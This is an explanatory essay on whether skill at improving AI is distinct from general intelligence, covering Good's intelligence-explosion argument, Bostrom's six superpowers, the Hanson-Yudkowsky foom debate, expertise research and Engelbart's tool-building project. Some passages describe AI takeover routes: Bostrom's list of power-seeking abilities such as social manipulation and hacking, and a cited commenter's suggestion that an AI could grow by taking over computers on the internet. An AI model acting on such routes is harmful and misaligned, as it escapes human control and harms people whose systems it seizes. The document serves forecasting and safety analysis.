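# Is Making AI Systems Smarter a Skill of Its Own, Separate from General Intelligence?

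## What does it mean to say that improving AI is a skill of its own?

People, and increasingly artificial intelligence (AI) systems, improve AI by finding changes that make it more capable or that deliver the same capability for less money. AI-improving skill is the ability to find such changes. Forecasters disagree about whether it is a distinct ability. Some treat it as a speciality, like surgery or violin-making, that a person, a company or a machine could master while staying ordinary at everything else. Others think it is general intelligence, the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks including unfamiliar ones, applied to AI. The answer matters because a machine that needed only this skill to speed up its own development might arrive well before one that could do a lawyer's or a biologist's job.

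### How an AI system gets better

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers automatically. It shows the network examples, measures its errors, adjusts each number slightly to reduce those errors, and repeats this many times.

Someone who wants a better system can change four things. The architecture is the plan of the network, which sets the calculations it performs and how results pass from one to the next. The training method covers the rule for adjusting the network's numbers and the kind of success that is rewarded. The data are the examples used in training, which may be text from the internet, demonstrations by experts, or problems and solutions generated by an AI system. Computing power is the supply of chips and running time, and more of it lets a developer train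 a larger network on more data. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, sort improvements into hardware advances, meaning better or more plentiful chips, and software advances, meaning better data, algorithms, code and research processes. A company can use a system with better software for further research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

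Experiments tie the four together. Suppose a researcher suspects that a new rule for adjusting the numbers would let networks learn from fewer examples. She trains two small networks on the same data with the same computing power, one under the old rule and one under the new, and compares their errors. If the new rule produces fewer errors, she tries it at larger sizes, since a gain in a small network may vanish in a big one. Her company uses the rule in a full training run, which can take three months or more, only after those tests. Experiments also take up chips that the company could use for training, so nobody can try everything. Part of the skill is therefore research taste, the judgement about which questions and experiments are worth the time and computing power.

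Some of the work of improving AI looks narrow, such as making one calculation run faster. Other parts draw on mathematics, published research and a sense of why an experiment went wrong. One could argue from the job description alone that improving AI is a speciality, or that it isn't.

### Good's argument

The best-known argument about machines that design machines gets by without any special skill. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, published it as Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The core is only a few sentences long, and Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes them. Spelled out, with the steps that Good left for the reader to supply, it runs as follows:

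1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer of machines than any human.
4. Human designers, weaker as they are, managed to build the ultraintelligent machine. A better designer could presumably build something better still.
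5. The new machine could do the same again, and so could its successor. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

The philosopher Toby Ord writes the last step as a chain in which AI₁ creates AI₂, which creates AI₃, and so on. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he notes that Good's wording only implies this repetition.

Only the move from step 1 to step 3 matters for whether improving AI is a separate skill. That move is purely logical, because whoever is better at everything is better at each thing on the list. Good didn't need to assume a separate talent for machine design, and he didn't assume one.

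An earlier version of the argument, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), shows more plainly that he saw machine design as specialist knowledge that a machine would learn after acquiring general ability, as a human engineer does. Good imagined engineers first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a small further cost, a "baby Newton". They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might hit a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

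The argument is weaker at steps 4 and 5, and Good was too confident in saying that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Being a better designer does not guarantee that each new machine improves on the last by enough to keep the chain going. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis: a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that the more intelligent system can design. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a nuclear pile, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron goes on to release. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago in 1942 had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. Yudkowsky warns that minds need not behave like uranium, but the same arithmetic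 separates an explosion from a "fizzle", in which each round of improvement yields less than the one before. In the models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Good's explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some part of the loop becomes a bottleneck. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that people in the field remain divided over whether such an explosion is possible.

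These doubts don't affect the logic of the first three steps, though that logic leaves a different gap. Good showed what a machine better than humans at everything could do, but not that a machine needs to be better at everything to do it. If a machine surpassed humans only at designing AI systems, step 3 would still hold, and steps 4 and 5 would be no more doubtful than before. But it would be unclear what improves from one machine to the next, since each successor might be a better thinker in general or only a better designer of AI systems.

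### Bostrom's list of six abilities

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six abilities that would matter to a machine trying to gain power, which he called superpowers: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Intelligence amplification is close to the skill of improving AI. Bostrom included AI programming and cognitive enhancement research in it, and wrote that a system could use it to bootstrap its own intelligence. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, draws the general lesson that AI agents might have very different skill profiles, and that one with strong AI research skills might use them to build the social skills it lacked.

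He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A company that was merely the best AI developer in the world would fall far short of that standard.

Bostrom expected an early self-improving machine to lean towards mathematics, programming and engineering. But building a machine with even one of the six superpowers seemed to him "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence, and he left it unclear whether a machine could have some of them for long without the rest. A machine good enough at amplification would soon gain the abilities it lacked. He and Good therefore disagree mostly about order. In Good's account, the ability to design AI systems arrives together with every other ability, while Bostrom allows that it could arrive first.

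### Three claims under one phrase

People who call AI improvement "a skill of its own" may be making any of three claims, and arguments for one are often mistaken for arguments for another.

- The skill is *separable* if someone can raise it to a very high level without raising most other abilities to match.
- It is *concentrated* if one organisation can hold it while others lack it.
- It is *self-feeding* if its products raise the skill itself.

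Chess is the clearest case of a separable skill, because programs that can do nothing else beat every human player. But chess skill is not self-reinforcing in the relevant sense. Although a program can learn from games against itself, programmers devised its learning procedure, and a stronger player is no better at devising such procedures. Chess skill is not concentrated either, since anyone can download a program that beats the world champion.

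Literacy does help produce more literacy, because people who read and write well produce the dictionaries and schoolbooks that teach the next generation to read and write better. But no organisation can keep literacy from the others, and it is a poor candidate for a separable skill because it improves so many other abilities.

Silk making was a concentrated skill. China kept the craft secret for over two thousand years and punished the export of silkworms with death. The monopoly was immensely valuable, but the skill was not self-feeding, because silk cloth did not make anyone better at producing silk. Good's ultraintelligent machine would have a self-feeding skill that was not separable from its general intelligence. Whether that skill was concentrated would depend on whether rivals could build such a machine too.

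The self-feeding claim links AI-improving skill to recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. Despite the name, the process need not involve one AI rewriting itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that it can run through a whole research arrangement of AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computers. The gains can come from better code and designs, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds better data and a better division of labour among many AI agents. Ord uses the term for everything from humans still doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases in which the gains quickly fizzle out. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky's original usage was stricter and required a system to expand its capacity to improve, not just perform better at its tasks.

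The stricter usage matters because one-off gains are so common. Suppose an AI system finds a way to run its successor's calculations a tenth faster. All later research benefits, but the improvement is recursive only if the successor is also better at finding the next such saving. Wen (2026) likewise states in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement.

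### What each claim changes in a forecast

Whether the skill is separable mainly affects timing. If it is not, AI will take over AI research at about the same time as most other intellectual work, and the public will have had warning from AI's progress in other office jobs. If it is, AI could take over AI research while still failing at much of what people do for a living. Chan and colleagues give four reasons to expect AI research to be automated early: the work is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, automating it offers a large competitive advantage, and AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows. These are reasons for companies to automate this work first, but they do not show that a system could do it without broad ability. A widening gap between a system's results on AI research and its results on everything else would be evidence of separability.

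A high score on AI research alone would not show that improving AI is a separate skill. *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese explainer from 虎嗅网, says that OpenAI now reports such a score. OpenAI's "RSI Index" covers jobs such as debugging research systems and tuning training recipes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on it, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or their weights. Even if it had, the 16-point rise would be just as consistent with a model that had become better at most things.

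Whether one project could pull ahead and stay there depends on how concentrated AI progress is. Yudkowsky describes a view, which he tentatively attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, in which no single agent ever contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, so AI gradually speeds up the whole economy and no one gets far ahead. If progress is concentrated instead, a small lead can grow large. For example, if a company stays three months ahead of a rival on the same path while AI-driven research becomes ten times faster at both, its lead would equal thirty months of progress at today's pace. Ord gives this widening gap as one reason to fear a winner-take-all contest.

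The warning signs would be secrecy and a growing gap between what a company uses internally and what its competitors can match. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report that the AI company Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to AI help with writing code. In a small example of such secrecy, Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying that it might help other companies develop similar techniques. This suggests that Anthropic thinks it has know-how worth keeping from competitors, but also that they could use it if they saw it, which would make Anthropic's monopoly on it fragile.

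If AI systems use this skill to make their successors better at it, progress could keep accelerating even if nobody adds researchers or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this self-sustaining acceleration and distinguishes it from a feedback loop, which most technologies arguably have. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), it begins when gains in research ability in one development cycle produce further gains in the next faster than the remaining problems get harder. This threshold isn't tied to a particular level of intelligence, so a system could cross it without any striking result on a general test. The share of a company's code that AI writes is also a poor indicator, since it could approach 100% while each generation was no better than the last at finding improvements.

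Better evidence would come from giving an older and a newer system the same computing power and improvement task, and checking whether the newer one finds larger gains. Wen reports that some systems have improved how they produce their later updates in limited settings, but that existing studies do not establish reliably accelerating self-improvement. Frontier AI companies do not publish most of the relevant measurements. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standardised reports on them, including the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and how quickly algorithms become more efficient.

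## How would this skill differ from general intelligence?

How easily skill at improving AI can be separated from general intelligence depends partly on the definition of general intelligence. Psychologists define it from test scores, while some computer scientists define it as success at reaching goals or as efficiency in learning.

### Three definitions

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Later researchers found the same pattern in vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and puzzles with shapes. Factor analysis, a statistical method, reduces these correlations to a few underlying dimensions. The largest is the general factor, or *g*, which typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people on a broad set of tests. If general intelligence is *g*, the question is whether people who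 are good at improving AI are simply people with a high *g*, and a large enough survey could answer it. But *g* describes how people differ from one another, and abilities that go together in people need not go together in a machine, as with a pocket calculator that is better than anyone at arithmetic but can't define a word.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would cover machines too. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a sum:

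Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent and μ is an environment, which could be a game, a maze or anything else that gives rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate, and each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. A ten-bit environment has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a twenty-bit one about one in a million. Nobody can compute K in general, so the formula is an ideal and not a usable test.

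AI research would be one environment among infinitely many in this sum, and a complicated one with a tiny weight. A system could go from hopeless to brilliant at it and barely change its total. So the definition doesn't require the two abilities to go together, and whether they do in practice depends on how real systems learn.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old. If two students get the same exam mark, one after ten hours of study and the other after a thousand, they are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first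 is far more intelligent.

A company could train a system on a million solved research problems until it did very well on similar ones, without making it any more intelligent in Chollet's sense. This seems to favour treating the skill as separate from general intelligence, but research problems change. Once someone has found a better training rule, the next gain has to come from somewhere less familiar. Anyone who keeps improving AI for years therefore has to keep learning new things from little evidence, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

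### The parts of the job

The kinds of work involved in improving AI differ in how much they depend on general ability, how much they depend on knowledge of the field, and how soon a researcher finds out whether she was right. The ratings here are rough judgements based on the nature of the work, not measurements.

| Part of the work | General ability | Knowledge of the field | Time until feedback |
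|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing ideas | High | High, since others have tried most obvious ideas | Days for a small test, months for a large one |
| Choosing experiments (research taste) | High | High, and much of it unwritten | Weeks to years |
| Writing and debugging code | Medium | Medium, and mostly public | Seconds to hours, though some bugs stay hidden for weeks |
| Running experiments at scale | Medium | High, and often particular to one company's machines | Minutes for a crash, weeks for a slow fault |
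| Reading results | High | Medium | Often slow, and sometimes none at all |
| Preparing data | Low for cleaning, high for designing new tasks | High, including knowledge of subjects other than AI | Days to months |

These parts overlap more than the table suggests. Most faulty programs fail visibly, but a faulty training program may run to the end and produce a network only slightly worse than it should be. The researcher then has to work out whether her idea was bad, her code was wrong or the difference was luck, since two networks that start from different random numbers rarely finish with the same score. To do this, she needs both the reasoning that experimental scientists use in any field and knowledge of what a healthy training run looks like.

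Preparing training data draws on knowledge from outside machine learning. A company that wants its model to improve at contract law needs contracts, questions about them, and a person or program that can tell good answers from bad ones. A system that understood only machine learning could still make training faster or cheaper, but it would struggle to recognise progress in subjects it knew nothing about.

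Research taste is the best candidate for a talent separate from general intelligence. It includes judging which ideas to test and when to abandon a direction. Suppose a company has thousands of plausible ideas, one in twenty of which would work at full scale, and enough chips to test ten a month. If it picks at random, it can expect one success every two months. A researcher whose picks succeed one time in five would average two a month, four times as many, with the same chips.

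Taste is also hard to learn from books, because researchers rarely publish their many failed attempts. The most important feedback comes from full training runs, but these take three months each, so a researcher who follows one after another will see only about forty in ten years. Each run combines many changes, so she cannot tell even from a successful one which of her judgements were right.

### The case for one underlying ability

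Yudkowsky thinks that a single kind of ability underlies all this work. He calls it optimisation power, the ability to steer events towards outcomes that rank high in one's preferences and would be unlikely by chance. He proposed measuring it by finding the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, then counting how many times the whole set must be halved to reach that share. Each halving is one bit, so an engineer who finds the best of 1,024 training recipes has exerted ten bits of optimisation, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one.

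Yudkowsky reserves the word "intelligence" for optimisation that is efficient and works across many domains, which excludes a chess program that optimises strongly but only over a chessboard. He treats the design of minds as one of those domains. In the abstract of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he says the key issue is the return on using computing power or better algorithms for mental work that produces larger, faster or better-designed minds.

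Chollet argued in 2017 that no intelligence is general in this way, because every mind is specialised for the problems of its own surroundings. Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed that no learner can do well on every conceivable problem, but argued that the real world is orderly enough for one learner to do well on a great many of its problems. Human history supports his view. Our ancestors didn't evolve to do calculus or design computer chips, yet people with much the same brains learned to do both.

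Most of the measured evidence for a common ability comes from people. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the essayist Scott Alexander compares intelligence to strength. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother at boxing, lifting and gripping, and "strength" is a useful word because such abilities go together, even if nobody can say whether Tyson or Arnold Schwarzenegger is stronger overall. Alexander gives a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test, and 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands.

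A correlation of 0.72 between mathematical and verbal scores is high, but it still allows many people to be much better at one than the other. Squaring it gives 0.52, so one score accounts for about half of the variation in the other. About one person in 740 is three standard deviations above average in mathematics. If the scores follow bell curves, the average verbal score of these people will be about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, roughly the top 1.5 per cent. Only about one in nine of them will be as exceptional verbally as they are in mathematics.

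Alexander's other example is the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov, who scored 135 on an IQ test. Alexander notes that this can seem surprisingly low for the best player on earth, or surprisingly high for a man selected only for chess, since it is in the top one per cent. The score is consistent with a fairly weak link between chess skill and IQ. If chess skill followed a bell curve across the five billion people alive in the late 1980s, the best player would be about six standard deviations above average, and a correlation of 0.72 would predict an IQ well above 160. One man's score on one test proves little, but Burgoyne and colleagues pooled many studies in *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (2016) and found a correlation of only about 0.24 between chess skill and reasoning with unfamiliar material. Years of specialised study can evidently raise a skill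 far above what general ability would predict. Skill at AI research could be closely tied to general intelligence, as SAT scores are, or only weakly tied to it, as chess skill is.

The correlations don't show what causes them, either. Hanson points out that a general factor would appear even if the brain consisted of many separate modules that varied independently, as long as most tasks used many of them. For example, if two tests each draw on a random 72 per cent of a thousand equally important modules, they will share about 518 modules, and people's scores on them will correlate at about 0.72, even though nothing in the brain corresponds to general intelligence.

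How separable AI research skill is from general intelligence depends mainly on how much of the machinery behind it other tasks also use. It matters less whether the tests share one powerful process or 518 small modules. In either case, anyone who improved the shared part to do better AI research would get better at much else too.

### Hanson and Vinding against a single ability

Hanson's main objection is that nobody can work on intelligence as such. He made the point in a 2011 parody, "The Betterness Explosion", part of which the writer Richard Hanania reads aloud in the interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. In the parody, someone discovers a theory of betterness and uses it to improve her health, wealth and work habits. Now better herself, she improves the theory, and after a few more rounds she could conquer the world. The story is absurd because the word "better" expresses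 our approval of things but doesn't identify any property they share.

In the interview, Hanson asks whether intelligence is an abstraction with a "knob" that someone could turn. Walmart can do a vast range of mental tasks, but it can't become richer just by deciding to. He also draws on the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, who arranged knowledge in a hierarchy from abstract to specific. The manager of a coal plant uses some thermodynamics, but she also has to know where the pipes run and which employees work which shifts. Abstract discoveries apply more widely, so each is worth more, but Hanson thinks most useful knowledge is specific. On this view, a researcher studying intelligence in general would find little to discover.

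The parody is weaker than the argument about knowledge. A better cup of tea and a better tax code share no mechanism, whereas the mental tasks one brain performs share neurons, a blood supply and years of schooling. Since 2011, developers have also found something like a general way to improve AI systems. Alexander points out that larger networks trained on more data improve at many tasks together. GPT-4, for example, beats GPT-2 at both verbal and mathematical problems. But scaling up costs money, and finding cheaper ways to do it may still depend on the kind of detailed knowledge Hanson has in mind.

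His second post, "I Still Don't Get Foom" (2014), responds to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in one machine's abilities.) In it, Hanson defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. A system probably needs thousands of good modules to perform well across a wide range of tasks, and the same is true of innovating across that range. He rejects the hope that a small project could get ahead by specialising in the nature of innovation or intelligence, because he doubts that anyone can usefully specialise much in those subjects. To be much better at learning, a project would have to be much better at "hundreds of specific kinds of learning" (quoted in Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*).

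Hanson supports this with his nine years as an AI researcher, during which he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another, and getting many details right mattered more. He compares expecting a single project to invent superintelligence to hearing in the year 1000 that "industry" is coming and picturing a blacksmith forging one by himself. Tomasik adds the researcher Anders Sandberg's point that as knowledge grows, people have to specialise, so a project needs experts in more areas and cannot stay small. In *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Muehlhauser (2016) reports that Hanson later described the scenario he doubts as a small team finding a big innovation in AI software architecture and applying it to its own system.

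Part of this is now out of date. In 2014 developers mostly used different designs for translating text, recognising images and playing games. They now train single networks on many kinds of material, often with the same basic architecture, the transformer, so a better training method can improve many kinds of learning at once. Hanson could fairly reply that the hundreds of specifics are now in the data. In Tomasik's own experience, the data matters more than the choice of algorithm. A model still needs good examples of legal work to learn law.

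If Hanson is right, skill at improving AI is not separable, though his reason is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky expects an outstanding improver of AI to be good at most things because one ability underlies them all. Hanson would expect the same breadth because he thinks no such ability exists, so excelling requires a great many small ones.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding goes further than Hanson. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, which excerpts his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, he says that he might count as an "intelligence eliminativist". He thinks that what we call intelligence comes from a large collection of tools, inside and outside the brain, with no special ingredient behind them. Human ingenuity is just one component of the system that designs new machines, alongside software that already makes calculations no person could. He grants that IQ predicts a good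 deal, but compares it to a country's gross domestic product (GDP), a single informative number that depends on countless things and that nobody expects to explode once it reaches a certain level.

The comparison is a good reason not to treat a summary number as a thing in itself, but it doesn't show that the parts being summarized have no common cause. Cheap energy raises output in almost every industry at once, and a larger or better-trained network may similarly improve performance across mental tasks.

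Vinding also answers a critic who cites John von Neumann, a mathematician whose achievements were far beyond the reach of an average brain. Vinding accepts that von Neumann was a genius of the highest rank but thinks he would have been a poor choice to take over the world. He cites a remark attributed to von Neumann that if others proposed bombing tomorrow, he would ask why not today. This is a reasonable answer about politics but a much weaker one about designing machines, because von Neumann did major work in pure mathematics, quantum physics, economics and computer design, the kind of technical fields that AI research draws on. If he is any guide, skill at improving AI might be separate from charm and political judgement but closely tied to general technical ability.

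### Are top researchers gifted or trained?

Research on human experts gives some idea of how far training alone can take someone. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to players of different strengths for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. A master did far better than a beginner on positions from real games. When the experimenters placed the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared. He had done better because he had learned to recognise thousands of patterns that occur in chess, not because he had a better memory in general, and he could not use those patterns anywhere else.

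Other evidence suggests that expertise transfers poorly between fields. In *transfer learning in humans*, the writer niplav looked for training that would help an average adult learn a broad set of other skills much faster. For someone entering a field without experts, niplav recommends learning related fields, "the closer the better", but admits that such recommendations are unsatisfying. School courses in decision-making and statistical reasoning have shown medium-sized benefits, but mostly in older psychology papers of doubtful quality. Training in one task can even make someone worse at a similar one, as when a person used to driving on the right has to drive on the left.

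Top researchers are probably not purely the product of training. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald pooled the available studies in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (2014) and found that practice left most of the variation in performance unexplained in every area they examined. Practice accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in games, 21 per cent in music and less than 1 per cent in the professions. The last figure is shaky, because practice is hard to define in an office job and few studies had tried.

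Ability seems to account for some of the rest, even among highly selected people. In *Ability Differences among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008), Park, Lubinski and Benbow followed mathematically gifted 13-year-olds into adulthood. Among those who earned similar advanced degrees, the ones with higher mathematics scores at 13 later produced more patents and scientific publications. So there was no level above which extra ability stopped mattering. Comparisons within one AI company would tend to hide this effect, because the company has already turned away most people with lower scores.

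The careers of AI researchers suggest that able outsiders can learn the field fairly quickly. Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist before he helped work out how language models' performance improves with size. Stories like his can overstate how easy the switch is, since physicists who tried AI and failed are less famous. But AI is a young field whose methods go out of date within years, which limits the advantage a veteran can gain from decades of accumulated knowledge.

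Top researchers therefore probably have both high general ability and specialised training. General ability affects how fast they learn the field and how well they cope when its methods change. From their training, they know which ideas have already failed and what a strange result probably means.

Research taste may be an exception to this, since it is unclear how well anyone can learn it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that experts' intuitions deserve trust only when the work contains stable regularities and the expert has had the chance to learn them through practice and timely feedback. Small AI experiments meet both conditions reasonably well, because a researcher can run hundreds and see the results within days. Bets on whole research directions meet neither, so luck may explain much of a researcher's reputation for choosing them well. An AI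 system that could run many thousands of small experiments would get far more practice than any human career allows, and might develop a kind of taste that people have had little chance to learn.

### What would count as a separable skill

Suppose that someone tested a large group of researchers, or of AI systems, on AI research, on a wide range of other tasks, and on knowledge of machine learning. One could then fit an equation:

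AI research score = a × general ability + b × field knowledge + remainder

If making AI systems smarter were a separate skill in a strong sense, it would show up as high scores that general ability and field knowledge together do not predict. The prediction should include field knowledge because otherwise every field with its own body of knowledge would count as a separate skill, and because a generally able system could acquire much of that knowledge by reading.

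Some of the differences in score that ability and knowledge don't explain are also due to error. If ability and knowledge together explained 64 per cent of the differences, and retesting showed that another 15 per cent was chance, 21 per cent would remain unexplained. Even that might reflect a familiar skill such as programming. If there were a real talent for improving AI, those who scored higher than predicted on one set of research problems would also do so on a quite different set.

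Even if general ability and training explained nearly all of this skill, it could still be separate in the everyday sense. Surgery would be a separate skill even if ability and training explained it completely, because a person can become an excellent surgeon without becoming a good lawyer. Similarly, a system with modest general ability and very deep knowledge of machine learning might still do much of the work of improving AI.

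The more direct test is to improve the skill and see what else improves. That is hard to do with people, since someone who spends ten years on AI research also learns to program, write and argue. A developer can do it with a model by training one copy on AI research alone, leaving another copy unchanged, and comparing the two on other tasks.

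## Could a company win by improving the tools it uses to make tools?

A company could specialise in improvement without using any AI, by building better tools for its own toolmakers. In November 2008 Hanson asked his blog readers whether such a company might take over the world, and he and Yudkowsky argued about it into December. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts. The case bears on two of the three claims: that a skill can be used to improve itself, and that one organisation can hold it.

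### Hanson's imaginary firm

In Hanson's terms, tools of type A "aid" tools of type B if people use A when they improve B. Some chains of aid loop back to the tool they started from. For example, a machinist can use a micrometer, which measures by turning a fine screw, to build a more accurate lathe. That lathe cuts more accurate screws, which make better micrometers.

The machinist's progress depends on how much of an improvement each tool passes on to the next. Suppose each passes on 80 per cent. A micrometer that is 10 per cent better then gives a lathe that is 8 per cent better, a screw that is 6.4 per cent better and a further gain of about 5 per cent in the micrometer. The next round adds less than 3 per cent, and the gains shrink towards zero, leaving the micrometer a little over 20 per cent better than at the start. If each tool passed on 110 per cent, the original 10 per cent would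 come back as 13 per cent after one round and 18 per cent after two, and the gains would keep growing. The ratio of each round's gain to the last, 0.51 in the first case and 1.33 in the second, corresponds to k in Fermi's nuclear pile.

Hanson notes that tools improve together fastest when only a few tools form the circle and each helps the next a lot. He calls such episodes storms of mutual improvement and says they usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He presumably means the rise of humans, farming and industry, the transitions he names in a later post.

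Hanson then asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist reviewing a business plan. A firm called UberTool has identified a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to spend millions of dollars on a burst of rapid mutual improvement. It may sell some minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to continue until its costs are low enough to let it enter and dominate most industries. The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that UberTool had even that tiny chance.

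Yudkowsky replied that the tools would have to be an innovation on the scale of human brains or industry; he thought farming was too low a standard. He would also distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted future cash flows, because people who really expected to take over the world wouldn't talk like that.

Few firms try this, for an ordinary commercial reason. A reader commenting on *[SEQ RERUN] A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson*, a later forum discussion, notes that a more efficient method costs the same for any firm to discover, but a large firm can apply it to more work. If the method costs $1 million to find and saves 1 per cent of costs, a firm that spends $1 billion a year recovers its money in about five weeks, while a firm that spends $10 million a year needs ten years. A small firm should therefore usually grow before it looks for better methods, whereas UberTool looks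 for better methods first. The same reader suggests that an AI might avoid this problem because it could grow while improving its methods, for instance by taking over computers on the internet, and because a business with no humans in it would probably contain many easy savings that nobody had looked for yet.

### Engelbart's attempt

Hanson thought that Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse, had come closest to a real UberTool. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) proposed to raise people's ability to understand and solve complex problems by jointly improving the physical objects they work with, the language they think in, their methods and their training. In one example, an architect designs a building on a screen, and the computer calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

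Engelbart is a test case because of the order in which he planned to work. He wanted to pursue the quickest gains first, then use the extra ability to find the next ones. His first prototype was to help people write computer programs, and building such a prototype also requires writing programs. He expected any one improvement to set off a chain of others, and compared the gains to those in travel since the days of horses and sailing boats.

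He later described the project in a memoir, which appears after a colleague's speech in *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*. One agency refused to fund him because it thought Palo Alto was too far from the centres of computer expertise for him to find staff. ARPA, the US defence department's research agency, began funding him in 1963, and NASA soon added support. The only suitable small computer he knew of cost over $100,000. After a crash, his team had to reload their program from paper tape.

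In 1968 the team demonstrated its work to a thousand computer professionals at a conference in San Francisco. The 90-minute demonstration included the mouse, on-screen text editing, linked documents, email and video conferencing. Irby, who was in the audience, was "completely blown away". The following week he sat in the personnel department of Engelbart's employer, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), until the project's technical chief came to see him, and Irby got a job.

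Hanson says that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and that the team dispersed. Engelbart puts this a few years later. He recalls that the team grew from about 18 people in 1969 to about 45 in 1976, and that it had substantial government support until 1977, when SRI transferred the business to Tymshare, a computer services company. But from 1974 the sponsors increasingly paid for applications and for other organisations' goals, and work on his own plan "virtually stopped". So work on the plan lasted about eleven years, and it stalled while the group still had sponsors and was still hiring.

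### Why the team didn't take off

In *Friendly Teams* (2008), Hanson says that Engelbart understood the key elements of tools that now make teams much more productive, yet his own team does not seem to have become radically productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson doubts that travelling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern tools would have helped Engelbart much. He argues that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually build up in a large community of people who make and use the tools. With a mouse, for example, someone has to decide how far the pointer moves for each inch of hand movement, how quickly two clicks must follow each other to count as a double click, and what happens when a user drops a file in the wrong place. A demonstration shows only a few of these decisions. Hanson then asks why, if the UberTool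 plan isn't credible, anyone should believe that a small team of AI minds, or a single one, could improve itself until it took over the world.

Yudkowsky's first reaction to the comparison was "What on Earth? With a mouse?", but he took it more seriously after reading the opening of the 1962 report. His post "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" argues that most of the work of writing or inventing happens in brain processes that people cannot observe in themselves, and that Engelbart's tools did not change those processes. A word processor makes it easy to move a paragraph, but the writer still has to think of the argument. Suppose Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of a writer's effort goes into struggling with the typewriter. A tool that he expected to make her 20 per cent more productive would then make her only 2 per cent more productive. If inventing tools is like writing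 in this respect, better tools will hardly speed up the next round of invention.

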